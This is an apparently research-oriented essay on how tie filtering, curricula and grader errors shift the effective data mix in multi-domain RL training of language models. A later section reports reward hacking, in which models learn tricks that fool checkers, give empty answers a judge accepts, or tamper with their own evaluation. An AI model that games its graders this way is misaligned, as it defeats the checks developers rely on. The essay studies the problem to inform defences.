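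By step 250, after 683,000 answers, the domains' cumulative shares were on average 0.027 percentage points from their targets. The shares in individual steps could have been much further off. At about 2,700 answers per step, a step in which function calling had 20% of the answers instead of 10% would change its cumulative share by only 0.04 points.

It is also unclear how much of the early skew the sampler had to correct. If the system draws prompts at fixed rates and eventually finishes every answer it starts, each task's share of completed answers approaches its target anyway, because the slow answers arrive later. A lasting skew needs another cause, such as the system abandoning some answers. The developers did not do a run with fixed sampling weights, which would have settled this, and they say they cannot isolate the sampler's effect on accuracy.

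A model trained with a target of 20% for every domain scored 70.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 75.0% on the 2025 AIME. The model trained with the chosen mix scored 70.8% and 78.3%. The standard deviations for the AIME scores were 5.5 and 2.8 points, so that difference could be due to chance. Doubling function calling's share from 10% to 20%, along with the other changes, therefore made little measurable difference on these tests. However, none of the benchmarks measures function calling or logic puzzles, the domains whose early shares were furthest from target.

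The adaptive sampler does not correct for the effect of ties. The run also uses DAPO's dynamic sampling, and the developers state that their sampler does not directly guarantee the mix after zero-advantage filtering. They expect harder domains to retain fewer answers, but they don't publish each domain's share after filtering. In the tool-calling runs of Liu, Qian and colleagues, only about 20% of prompts gave varying rewards. If function calling kept 20% of its groups here and the other domains kept 60%, its share would fall from 10% to under 4%. The 60% is invented and the 20% comes from smaller models, so this calculation only shows that a mix that is well controlled before filtering can still shift a lot afterwards.

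Counting retained groups in the same formula would only partly solve the problem. The sampler raises a domain's weight only while the domain is below its target, so a domain that always loses groups to ties must stay below target to keep the extra weight. The shares settle in proportion to w × √ā. In the later state of the three-grader example, they would settle at about 37% mathematics, 38% code and 25% writing, roughly halfway between the uncorrected mix of 25/45/30 and the intended 50/30/20. The ratio-preserving sampler avoids this gap because it estimates each task's retention and divides by it.

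## Do difficulty curricula correct the drift or add to it?

A difficulty curriculum chooses the next prompts by how often the model solves them or how much it seems to learn from them. In a mixed dataset, this can also change how many prompts each grader scores. If each domain has a fixed number of places in the batch, the curriculum only chooses prompts within each domain. If the trainer ranks all prompts together, a domain with many prompts of the favoured difficulty takes places from the others.

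### Fixed shares and a moving target

NVIDIA used fixed shares to train an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The data covered mathematics, code, science questions, structured output, instruction following, long documents and tool use. The curriculum works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the developers measure the model's pass rate on every prompt and remove the prompts it always solves.
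2. Every batch contains the same ratio of prompts from the different domains.
3. Within each domain, the trainer picks prompts whose recorded pass rates follow a bell curve. The centre of the curve falls steadily during training, so the prompts get harder.
4. When progress stalls, the developers measure the pass rates again with the best model so far and build a new curriculum.

Sampling prompts from each domain in a fixed ratio does not guarantee a fixed ratio of untied groups. By the share formula, the two ratios match only if every domain has the same retention rate.

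The moving target can bring retention rates closer together. Suppose mathematics and code each fill half the batch, with right-or-wrong graders and NVIDIA's sixteen answers per prompt. Suppose also that training has multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 55 in mathematics and by 7.4 in code:

| Recorded pass rate of the chosen prompts | Current pass rate, maths | Current pass rate, code | Maths share of untied groups |
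|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (target has not moved) | 98% | 88% | 22% |
| 12% (target has moved down) | 88% | 50% | 46% |

Choosing harder prompts restores most of the lost share, even though the trainer never counts ties. Some drift remains because the recorded pass rates go out of date faster in mathematics than in code. Measuring them again removes this error for a while. The method also needs enough hard prompts in every domain, because a domain with too few can't follow the target.

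NVIDIA's developers compared the curriculum with random sampling, using the same domain ratios for both. They report that the curriculum gave stable learning across domains, while random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones. The comparison supports ordering prompts by difficulty. It can't show whether fixed domain ratios help, because both runs used them, and it doesn't measure each domain's share of untied groups.

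Fixing the mix of domains also still lets the mix of graders change within a domain. For instruction following, NVIDIA had 46,000 prompts with programmatic constraint checks and 3,000 with a model judge. If these count as one domain and the constraint checks produce ties more often as the model improves, the judge's share of that domain's updates grows. This is an inference from the share formula, since the developers don't report retention by grader.

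### Equal draws and a separate scale for each task

In *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), Alibaba's Tongyi Lab balanced both difficulty and task type to train a model that reasons over long documents. Before training, the lab sorted each source's prompts into bins by pass rate and took the same number from each bin. During training, a sampler drew equally from five task types: multiple choice, reasoning across documents, reading comprehension, dialogue memory and numerical calculation. Similar spreads of difficulty should give tasks graded right or wrong similar retention at the start, but the bins can't keep retention equal once the tasks improve at different rates.

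The developers also changed how they calculate the advantage. They still subtract the group's mean reward, but divide by the standard deviation of all rewards from the same task type in the batch. Like GRPO's division, this cancels differences in reward scale between tasks, but it doesn't magnify tiny differences within a group. In the earlier example of eight correct answers with reward-model scores of 2.30 and 2.31, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1. If all the task's scores in the batch had a standard deviation of 0.5, the new advantages would be only +0.01 and −0.01.

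Task-level scaling can also slow the rate at which a saturated task loses weight. For a right-or-wrong task in which every prompt has pass rate p, a reward's expected distance from its group mean is 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G). Dividing by the task's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), leaves 2√(p(1 − p))(1 − 1/G). With groups of eight, a task at 95% has 0.44 times the weight of a task at 50%, compared with 0.25 under GRPO's division and 0.19 without any division. The benefit disappears if the task's prompts differ widely in difficulty, because those differences inflate the task's standard deviation. With half the prompts at 5% and half at 95%, the relative weight falls back to 0.19.

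The developers tested these changes on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with six long-document benchmarks. One of them, MRCR, asks the model to retrieve the right item from a long conversation containing several similar ones, and gives partial credit for text similarity:

| Training method | Average of six | MRCR | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.1 | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Equal draws from each task type | 56.9 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
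| Equal draws, scaled over the whole batch | 57.5 | 48.4 | 59.3 |
| Equal draws, scaled within each task type | 58.6 | 53.2 | 59.7 |

On its own, drawing equally from each task type raised MRCR by almost eleven points but lowered the average of the other five benchmarks by 1.2. This may simply be because dialogue tasks were rare in the data and the sampler gave the model more of them, but the developers do not publish how often random sampling drew them. Scaling within each task type then improved both MRCR and the average of the other five. Still, about four fifths of the total gain over GRPO comes from MRCR, so the ablation mainly shows that one task with partial credit had been getting too little weight.

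For the main model, a program first checks whether the output contains the reference answer, and a model judge grades the answers that fail this check. The five task types therefore do not correspond to five types of grader. To balance graders, a developer would have to group prompts by grader rather than by task type, and *QwenLong-L1.5* gives no evidence on how well that works.

### Difficulty pools shared by all tasks

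*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainer that sorts problems into easy, normal and hard pools by the model's observed solve rate. The developers can set how many problems to draw from each pool at every step, and an online filter discards tied groups.

If the pools are shared by all tasks, drawing by difficulty changes the domain mix. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 logic puzzles:

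| Pool | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Normal | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Hard | 500 | 5,000 |

If the trainer fills half the batch from the normal pool and half from the hard pool, mathematics falls from 50% to 21% of the sampled prompts before any group has tied. Separate pools for each domain would keep it at 50%.

Senghaas and colleagues don't say which arrangement they used. Their software merges the datasets of all environments into one and adds a label that routes each answer to its grader, so the program that schedules sampling needs no special code for multiple environments. This suggests that the domains shared pools, but a separate sampling rule could still have kept them apart.

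The published run seems to have relied little on the pools. It used the easy pool to retire prompts with a pass rate of 1, which the trainer never drew again. If sixteen correct answers in one group are enough to retire a prompt, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time has a 19% chance of being retired each time it is drawn. This rule removes prompts fastest from the tasks closest to saturation, however the pools are arranged. The developers also "carefully tuned" the data mix to balance performance across domains. They don't report the ratios or the tuning method, so readers can't tell how much drift this corrected.

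Difficulty labels assigned before training can also skew a shared threshold. Senghaas and colleagues rated the mathematics problems with a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length. They rated the code, science and logic problems with the ordinary instruction-following version. A mathematics problem might therefore look easier than a logic puzzle partly because a stronger model attempted it.

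### Letting the learning signal set the shares

Other curricula change the shares on purpose. One is SEC, the Self-Evolving Curriculum, which Ramesh and colleagues used as a baseline. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes SEC as a bandit method, meaning that it repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs by trying them. The options are task categories, and a category's payoff is the mean absolute advantage of its answers. SEC draws each category with a probability that grows exponentially with this payoff.

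Tied groups have zero advantage, so SEC draws less from tasks that tie often. But the remaining groups of those tasks still tie at the same rate, so the tasks lose weight twice. The table applies this rule to the later state of the three-grader example, with sampling probabilities proportional to exp(mean absolute advantage):

| | Maths, answer checker | Code, unit tests | Writing, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
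| Configured mix: prompts drawn | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Configured mix: share of absolute advantage | 22% | 51% | 27% |
| Advantage-based sampling: prompts drawn | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Advantage-based sampling: share of absolute advantage | 7% | 56% | 37% |

The configured 50/30/20 mix does not affect the last two rows, because the rule uses only the advantages. A more selective rule would move the shares further.

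In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) use changes in reward instead. They trained groups of cooperating agents on 147 environments, with graders that include test suites, investment returns and rubrics. The trainer first picks an environment, then a task within it. Picking the environment first is enough to change the nominal mix considerably, because science and education make up 15% of the environments but hold 85% of the tasks.

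For each environment, the trainer divides the change in mean reward at every step by the reward's recent standard deviation, so that graders with different reward scales can be compared. It keeps a running average of the result over roughly 140 steps and draws each environment with probability proportional to exp(|average| / 0.1). An average change of 0.1 standard deviations per step therefore makes an environment 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with flat rewards. Because the rule uses the absolute value, the trainer also returns to environments whose reward is falling, which a rule that permanently removes solved prompts can't do.

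After an environment stops improving, its running average takes about 99 steps to halve, which is nearly half of the 200-step run. Environments that the model always solves and those it always fails both lose places, because their rewards are flat. By contrast, MT-GRPO, from Ramesh and colleagues, shifts weight toward tasks that have stopped improving.

Zarov and colleagues rank tasks within each environment by the size of their advantages and give a tied group a score of zero. A small bonus for tasks the trainer hasn't used in a long time lets tied tasks come back. However, the trainer draws every task once before it repeats any, so the ranking only matters in environments small enough for the trainer to run out of new tasks. The benchmark gains in *Avalon-M1* come from the whole training recipe, so they are weak evidence for its sampler.

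SEC and *Avalon-M1* both rate a task by its own rewards or advantages. Yet Yao and colleagues' terminal agent got better at graph tasks after training only on debugging and systems tasks. A transferability curriculum would count such gains. If g is the update direction from task A, a small step along g changes the expected reward on task B roughly in proportion to the inner product of g and the gradient of B's expected reward. For each training task, the trainer could add up these products over all tasks, weighted by how much the developer cares about each, and sample more from the training tasks with the largest sums. A saturated task with no gradient would still not be sampled, but a task could stay in the mix after its own score had levelled off if training on it helped others. The estimates would be noisy and take a lot of compute, because each one needs gradients from several tasks.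 Yu, Zheng and colleagues leave transfer out of their curriculum and expect it to show up later in the rewards of the tasks that benefit.

### Does a large advantage mean that the model is learning?

Yu, Zheng and colleagues object that SEC measures how hard the trainer pushes the model, not whether the push works. A task stuck at a 50% pass rate keeps close to the largest possible mean absolute advantage, so SEC goes on favouring it even if the model never improves. Their alternative, PAC, uses this score for each task:

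utility = (1 + progress) × mean absolute advantage.

Progress is the slope of the task's mean reward over the last sixteen steps, divided by the sum of the absolute slopes of all tasks. To pick each prompt, PAC draws a utility for every task from a probability distribution and takes the task with the highest draw, so it still tries tasks whose utility is uncertain.

One of their experiments mixed three tasks with different graders. A program checked mathematics answers against references, unit tests scored code, and another checker scored puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 400 steps and averaged the results over three runs. DUMP is another curriculum based on advantages, and the mathematics column averages three benchmarks:

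| Method | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares | 45.0% | 21.7% | 64.0% | 43.5% |
| SEC | 35.2% | 21.4% | 85.1% | 47.2% |
| DUMP | 38.0% | 20.8% | 87.3% | 48.7% |
| PAC | 44.6% | 21.8% | 88.8% | 51.7% |

At this size, SEC gained 21 points on logic and lost almost ten on mathematics, which is consistent with the criticism. PAC avoided the loss, and nearly all of its gain over random sampling came from logic. With Qwen2.5-32B, however, SEC beat random sampling on mathematics too, by 54.5% to 49.7%. The random-sampling runs may have been unlucky, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on MATH-500 than the 7-billion-parameter one (64.8% against 72.7%). PAC still had the best average, at 60.0%, but led DUMP by only 1.1 points.

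It is less clear that the progress term caused the improvement. Yu, Zheng and colleagues report that removing it lowers the 7B average from 51.7% to 47.2%. But all six values for this ablation are identical to SEC's, so the row probably repeats the SEC result. If so, the drop reflects both the missing progress term and SEC's different sampling rule. A better comparison is between SEC and the version of PAC that keeps the progress term but uses SEC's kind of sampling. That version averaged 49.6% and recovered most of the mathematics score, at 43.9%. By this estimate, the progress term accounts for roughly half of PAC's advantage over SEC.

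The published sampling shares also make it possible to estimate the effective mix during the PAC run. The second figure in each cell below is the task's share of total absolute advantage, calculated from its sampling share and mean absolute advantage:

| Steps | Mathematics: drawn / effective | Code: drawn / effective | Logic: drawn / effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 33% / 29% | 33% / 31% | 33% / 40% |
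| 101–150 | 20% / 18% | 20% / 14% | 60% / 69% |
| 351–400 | 37% / 45% | 38% / 42% | 25% / 14% |

Logic's effective share rose to more than two thirds and then fell to about a seventh, so the curriculum first amplified the drift toward logic and later the drift away from it. In the averages plotted by Yu, Zheng and colleagues, logic's mean absolute advantage fell from 0.60 to 0.15, about half the final level of the other two tasks, while its progress stayed at least as high as theirs throughout. In this run, the advantages alone would therefore have moved prompts away from logic, and the progress term slowed the shift. Yu, Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the later shift to the progress term, and write that logic's advantages fell by only about half and stayed comparable to those of the other tasks, which contradicts their plotted averages.

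### Should the mix follow the signal?

The main argument for letting the shares drift is that it saves compute. In the three-grader example, holding the configured mix takes about a third more generated groups than letting it drift. The configured shares are also a guess, made before training, about where practice will help, so a sampler that adjusts them using results from the run may choose better ones. On a set of puzzles with nine combinations of type and difficulty, PAC reached SEC's final average in about 143 steps with Qwen2.5-7B, while SEC needed 227.

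Developers who fix the shares can reply that a learning signal measures what the model is learning, which may differ from what it ought to learn. NVIDIA's developers also found that training on a single environment often caused lasting damage to performance on other benchmarks. Training on one environment is an extreme case of drift, but the result suggests that a skill can still need practice after its scores level off. The rule in *Avalon-M1* only partly meets that need, because it brings a task back after its reward has started to fall.

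PAC's experiment gives a limited test of the two positions. Its average score weights mathematics, code and logic equally. If a developer instead weighted them at 50%, 30% and 20%, SEC would lose its lead over random sampling, scoring 41.1% against 41.8%, while PAC would still lead with 46.6%. Following the learning signal can therefore serve a developer's goals better than fixed equal shares, but a method that beats random sampling under one set of priorities may not do so under another.

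Whether benchmark scores can reveal harm from drift depends on why the developer chose the shares. If the shares were only a means to good scores, the scores can show whether drift did harm. But a developer may also keep a reward model's share small to limit the influence of its noise. Mellum 2's developers were concerned about such noise, which suggests this motive. Higher accuracy on mathematics would not show that the limit had become unnecessary. Samplers based on absolute advantage are risky in this case, because reward models and finely graded judges rarely give every response in a group the same score. Their advantages therefore stay nonzero, while those of answer checkers fall to zero when scores tie. This is an inference from how the graders score, since Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested only verifiable rewards and warn that learned reward models may need a more robust measure of progress.

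A developer can also combine the two approaches by fixing each grader type's share and using the learning signal to select tasks within each type. NVIDIA's curriculum is structured this way, but by domain rather than grader type. To keep the shares fixed in the updates as well as in the prompts drawn, the trainer would have to count only the groups that remain after filtering, as the ratio-preserving sampler does.

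## Does the filter favour graders that make mistakes?

A ratio-preserving sampler can set how many retained groups each grader supplies, but it doesn't check whether their scores are right. The filter keeps groups whose scores differ, whether the difference comes from a grading mistake or a real difference in quality.

If the model never solves a prompt, every group ties under a perfect checker. If the checker wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 15% of groups of eight (1 − 0.98⁸) contain at least one accepted answer, and 93% of those contain exactly one. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. In a group of G answers, a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1), the largest that GRPO can give.

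The same happens with prompts the model always solves. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of the answers, 15% of the groups pass the filter, and an answer that is the only one rejected in its group gets an advantage of −2.65.

These rewards look exactly like those a perfect checker would give on a very hard or nearly mastered prompt. If the model really solves a prompt 2% of the time, the filter also keeps 15% of that prompt's groups, with the same advantages. A filter that uses only rewards therefore can't separate the two cases.

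Errors matter more as fewer prompts remain on which the model really does sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Suppose the model solves some of a task's prompts half the time and the rest either always or never, and the checker gets 2% of verdicts wrong in each direction:

| Prompts solved half the time | Groups of eight retained | Share that vary only through errors | Their share of absolute advantage, divided by σ |
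|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 9% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| 5% | 19% | 74% | 67% |

In the last row, the checker is right 98% of the time, but most of the reward signal comes from its mistakes. Refilling a batch of 512 raises the number of groups whose rewards vary only because of grading errors from about 73 to about 380. The share of these groups also rises with group size. With sixteen answers per prompt, 28% of the groups on an unsolvable prompt pass the filter, and the share in the last row rises from 74% to 84%.

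Even with a perfect checker, some groups still have mixed scores late in training. In Bay and Yearick's model of training, the share of discarded groups rises as the policy masters more prompts but levels off below one, because some prompts continue to get both right and wrong answers. Checker errors would add to the retained groups, and counting those groups would not reveal the errors.

### Which graders gain from their errors?

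Graders differ in the direction of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of grading errors. They cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model doing the same job wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. These rates give an estimate of how many groups of eight would survive on prompts where every answer deserves the same score:

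| Grader | True result | Error rate | Retained, independent errors | Retained, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | All wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule-based checker | All right | 10.4% | 58% | 22% |
| Model judge | All wrong | 33.6% | 96% | 52% |
| Model judge | All right | 16.2% | 76% | 32% |

The last column allows for errors that come in clusters. A checker that can't parse a certain way of writing a fraction may reject all eight correct answers, and then the group ties. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, across 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column assumes this correlation and a beta distribution of error rates across prompts. Under these assumptions, survival at a 2% error rate falls from 15% to about 5%.

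Xin warns that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, since a checker can wrongly reject answers only on prompts that the model can solve. The measurement also covers only rule-based checkers, so applying it to a judge is a guess.

Errors can also hide useful differences between answers. The strictest of Xin's four checkers gave every answer the same reward in 67.0% of the groups, and the most lenient did so in 64.8%. The choice of checker alone therefore determined whether at least 2.2% of the groups had a reward gradient.

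So on prompts the model can't solve, the filter would favour this judge over this rule-based checker. The estimate comes from one benchmark and one pair of graders, and other graders make different kinds of mistakes. Gupta and Joshi also list a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs, although suites written by a language model often reject correct ones.

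### Do rare successes reach the model?

The argument assumes that prompts with pass rates near zero still contribute to training. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, 2026) counted how often such prompts do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 1,023 MATH prompts, in five runs with groups of eight. Earlier researchers had sorted these prompts into easy, learnable and "unlearnable". The model occasionally solved the "unlearnable" prompts but seemed not to improve on them.

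On average, an easy prompt contributed to 5.26 training steps per run, a learnable one to 3.13 and an "unlearnable" one to 2.14. Each of the 156 prompts in this analysis contributed in at least one of the five runs. The "unlearnable" prompts also improved, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. A simple lack of updates doesn't explain their slow improvement, because 35 of the 156 prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

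Many of these updates probably depended on one or two accepted answers. Chakma and colleagues report a mean 1/σ of 2.84 for the hard prompts' untied groups, which falls between the values for a group with one accepted answer (3.02) and a group with two (2.31). If some of those answers reached the right number through bad reasoning, reinforcing them would have helped the model little. The researchers could not check the reasoning because they had not stored the answers.

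Chakma and colleagues also conclude that a prompt that never earns a reward in training isn't necessarily beyond the model. Of 218 such prompts, 116 had at least one answer accepted in 128 later attempts. However, one accepted answer in 128 doesn't prove that the model can solve a prompt, because the checker may have made a mistake. A checker that accepted 0.6% of wrong answers would accept at least one answer for about 54% of unsolvable prompts, close to the observed 53%. Real successes are still the more likely explanation here, since rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept wrong answers.

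### Random errors mostly cancel

A group retained only because a grading error made its rewards differ is not necessarily harmful. Suppose every answer to a prompt is wrong and the checker's mistakes don't depend on what the answer says. Each answer is then equally likely to be accepted. Over many groups, updates that make an answer more likely cancel those that make it less likely, so the expected reward update is zero, though these groups still add noise. If the checker accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time, the updates accumulate in favour of that kind of answer.

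Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested random errors on OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters. He trained it on GSM8K for 80 steps, with 32 groups of eight per step, and reversed the checker's verdict on a random fraction of answers. The exact checker raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. The other runs kept these fractions of that gain:

| Grader used in training | First run | Second run |
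|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 91% | 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 61% | 83% |
| Format only, answer ignored | 30% | 16% |

The 30% figures come from a different set of test problems at step 60, and the exact checker has only one run, so small differences mean little. Under the retention formula, 57% of the groups on an unsolvable prompt would pass the filter at a 10% error rate, and 94% would at 30%. Many groups whose grades varied only because of errors must therefore have reached the model, yet the 10% runs lost almost nothing. Hou gives the number of retained answers for a standard run but not for the noisy ones, so his results can't confirm the calculation.

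He attributes the robustness to the division by σ, which he thinks exactly removes the average effect of reversed verdicts. It doesn't, because random reversals shrink the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers without shrinking σ in proportion. With large groups and 10% of verdicts reversed, the expected gap in advantage between a right and a wrong answer falls from 2.0 to 1.6 on a prompt that the model solves half the time, and from 4.6 to 2.3 on one that it solves 5% of the time.

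In a run with one grader, the optimiser can make up for much of this shrinkage by rescaling the whole gradient, but in a mixed run that rescaling can't restore the balance between a noisy grader and an accurate one. The noisy grader could then account for a large share of the retained groups but a much smaller share of the useful signal. This is an inference from the formulas, which Hou's experiments don't test because they used one grader at a time.

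### Wrong labels that the model can reproduce

An answer checker can work perfectly and still give wrong rewards if its stored answer is wrong. This matters only if the model sometimes writes that answer. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, a paper on speech recognition, contrasts this with imitation training, in which a wrong label pushes the model towards that label each time the model trains on it.

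According to *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a wrong label affects group-relative training only if a sampled answer matches it, and the effect is proportional to how often that happens. The paper calls this "self-limiting rather than self-correcting" because answers that match the wrong label are still reinforced.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the correct labels. "Inactive" labels were strings that the model was unlikely to write, so the groups tied. "Active" labels were wrong answers that the model had just written. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%:

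| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active labels did more damage than inactive ones at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. But the gap is small between 30% and 70%, so surviving the filter can't explain all the harm. Raising the share of inactive labels from 10% to 50% also lowered the score by about eight points, although inactive labels should only waste answers. Having fewer correct labels doesn't fully explain this drop, because with 4,000 problems and 50% inactive labels, the model had 2,000 correct labels and scored 40.5%, less than the 44.5% it reached with 720. A larger share of tied groups weakens each plain GRPO update, which may explain part of the loss.

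The active condition is also harsher than most real label errors. Each wrong label came from the model's current answers, so at least one answer in its group matched it, and the group would almost always pass the filter. If the filter kept half the groups with correct labels, the 10% with active wrong labels would make up about 18% of the retained groups.

Zhu and Kang (2026) tested whether dynamic sampling helps when labels are wrong in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own wrong answers as labels, after removing the 16.4% of supposedly wrong labels that were correct or had an unreliable reference. Training only on wrong labels gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. With half the labels wrong, DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, did about as well as plain GRPO, and both scored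 more than three points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct labels. Dynamic sampling keeps a question with a wrong label if some, but not all, of the sampled answers match that label.

Zhu and Kang's best evidence for the enrichment argument comes from training with random labels, such as an arbitrary whole number between 1 and 1,000. Most groups should tie under such labels, and the rest should survive mostly because an answer happened to match a wrong number. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. One would expect this drop if a few error-driven groups supplied nearly all the reward gradient, but Zhu and Kang don't report how many groups tied.

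### When the model learns to exploit the grader

The model can trigger some grading errors every time by writing a certain kind of answer. If it can't solve a prompt but 2% of its answers trick the grader this way, 15% of the groups survive the filter, as with random errors. But training on these groups reinforces the same trick each time. Once half the answers use it, 99% of the groups survive. When every answer uses it, all the answers in each group get the same score, and the filter drops the prompt.

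The filter therefore removes an exploited prompt only after the model has learned the exploit. The prompt then looks solved if judged by rewards alone, so a rule that permanently retires solved prompts would retire it too, and fixing the grader later would not bring it back.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed most of this cycle in controlled experiments. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on decimal arithmetic, with four answers per problem, and built specific faults into an otherwise exact checker. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the reward, so little learning signal remained, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with an exact checker.

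Other faults made the grader reward any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to add one such word while still reasoning mostly correctly, but with another it picked up a habit that ruined its arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% and 0.6%, against 85.6% with the exact checker. Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and that training could collapse even when that rate was very low. A rare exploit can start to spread even if groups containing it survive the filter only occasionally.

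Wrongly rejected answers did less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model first stopped using the format and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as usual. A large negative advantage for a correct answer can teach the model to write it differently, which delays learning without necessarily making the model less skilled in the end.

Exploits also appear without planted faults. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a model judge in which five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. They also summarise work by Wu on models that could tamper with their own evaluation, where cheating took hold most readily when honest rewards were scarce. This is consistent with the surviving groups then containing more exploits than honest successes.

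Wrongly accepted answers do not always become more common during training. In a study by Zhang that they cite, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not increase over 800 steps, so the model apparently found no general way to exploit the faulty tests.

None of these experiments directly measured whether filtering raises the share of exploitable graders. To measure this, researchers would have to identify which retained groups varied because of an exploit and compare their share with the same grader's share of the prompts. The experiments also don't show whether a trick learned from one grader spreads to prompts with other graders. There is some evidence that cheating carries over between stages of training. In work by Khalifa that Gupta and Joshi summarise, six models first imitated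 example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Audits, cut-offs and honest solutions

Developers can look for grading errors where they are most likely to matter. In the example of an unsolvable prompt, 93% of the surviving groups have exactly one accepted answer, so in most of them a stronger grader would need to recheck only one answer in eight. Checking before training can also help. Zhang sampled sixteen programs per task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the worst 18 suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

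Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which is meant to catch wrongly rejected answers. It sends only the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step 6% longer. The small model's false acceptance rate is unknown, so TinyV could add errors on unsolvable prompts while removing them on mastered ones.

Cut-offs take fewer resources because they need no second grader. Suppose the trainer keeps a group of eight only if it has at least two accepted and two rejected answers. On an unsolvable prompt where the grader wrongly accepts 2% of answers, the share of groups kept falls from 15% to 1%. In the last row of the first table, the share of kept groups that vary only through errors falls from 74% to 17%. But on a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, the share of groups kept falls from 57% to 19%. The rule therefore also reduces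 the weight of graders of hard tasks.

Pass-rate limits on whole prompts have a similar drawback, and the estimates behind them are unreliable. Chakma and colleagues estimate that two sets of hard prompts, each chosen with sixteen attempts per prompt, would share only 73% of their combined members, and that a 90% overlap would take about 242 attempts per prompt. The exact choice may not matter much, though. Models trained under two rules that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal differed by less than one point of accuracy, although the experiment was too small to measure such a difference reliably.

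Neither kind of cut-off stops an exploit that has begun to spread. As the exploit goes from rare to common, the prompt's pass rate moves through the middle of the range, where every difficulty filter keeps the prompt.

Methods that favour rare successes have the opposite problem. Doubling the advantages of correct answers in low-scoring groups, as Gan and colleagues do, would raise the advantage of a lone wrongly accepted answer from +2.65 to +5.29. A replay buffer that prioritises large advantages would also reuse that answer.

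If the model improves soon enough, correct solutions can come to outnumber wrong answers among those the checker accepts. If a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and the model never solves the prompt, every accepted answer is wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to about half when the model's true solve rate is 2%, to 15% at 10%, and to 2% at 50%. Training on other prompts can lead to the model's first correct solutions to this one.

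Yang and colleagues saw this happen with half the labels wrong. Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct more often on both wrongly and correctly labelled problems. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind. During the early phase, the researchers replaced a label with the model's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. With 50% active labels, this raised the average benchmark score from 35.5% to 41.9%. With 90%, the score reached only 25.1%, about the level of the untrained model.

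This repair needs answers that a program can compare and count, so it suits answer checkers better than judges of open-ended writing. It could also misclassify a spreading exploit as an emerging solution, because in both cases one kind of answer becomes steadily more common.

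## How can the effective mix be measured?

Readers can only estimate most of the shifts described so far, because developers rarely publish each grader's share of the data left after filtering. Training code could record that share with almost no extra computation, since it already has every reward. But the mix can change at several points between the dataset and the update, and the loss of groups with tied rewards is only one of them.

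### From the dataset to the gradient

Each measure below gives every grader type a share of some total. The later ones lie closer to the update.

| Measure | What it adds | Cost to log | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset prompts | The planned mix | None | Sampling weights, curricula |
| Sampled prompts | Weights, curricula, retired prompts | A counter | Late or abandoned answers |
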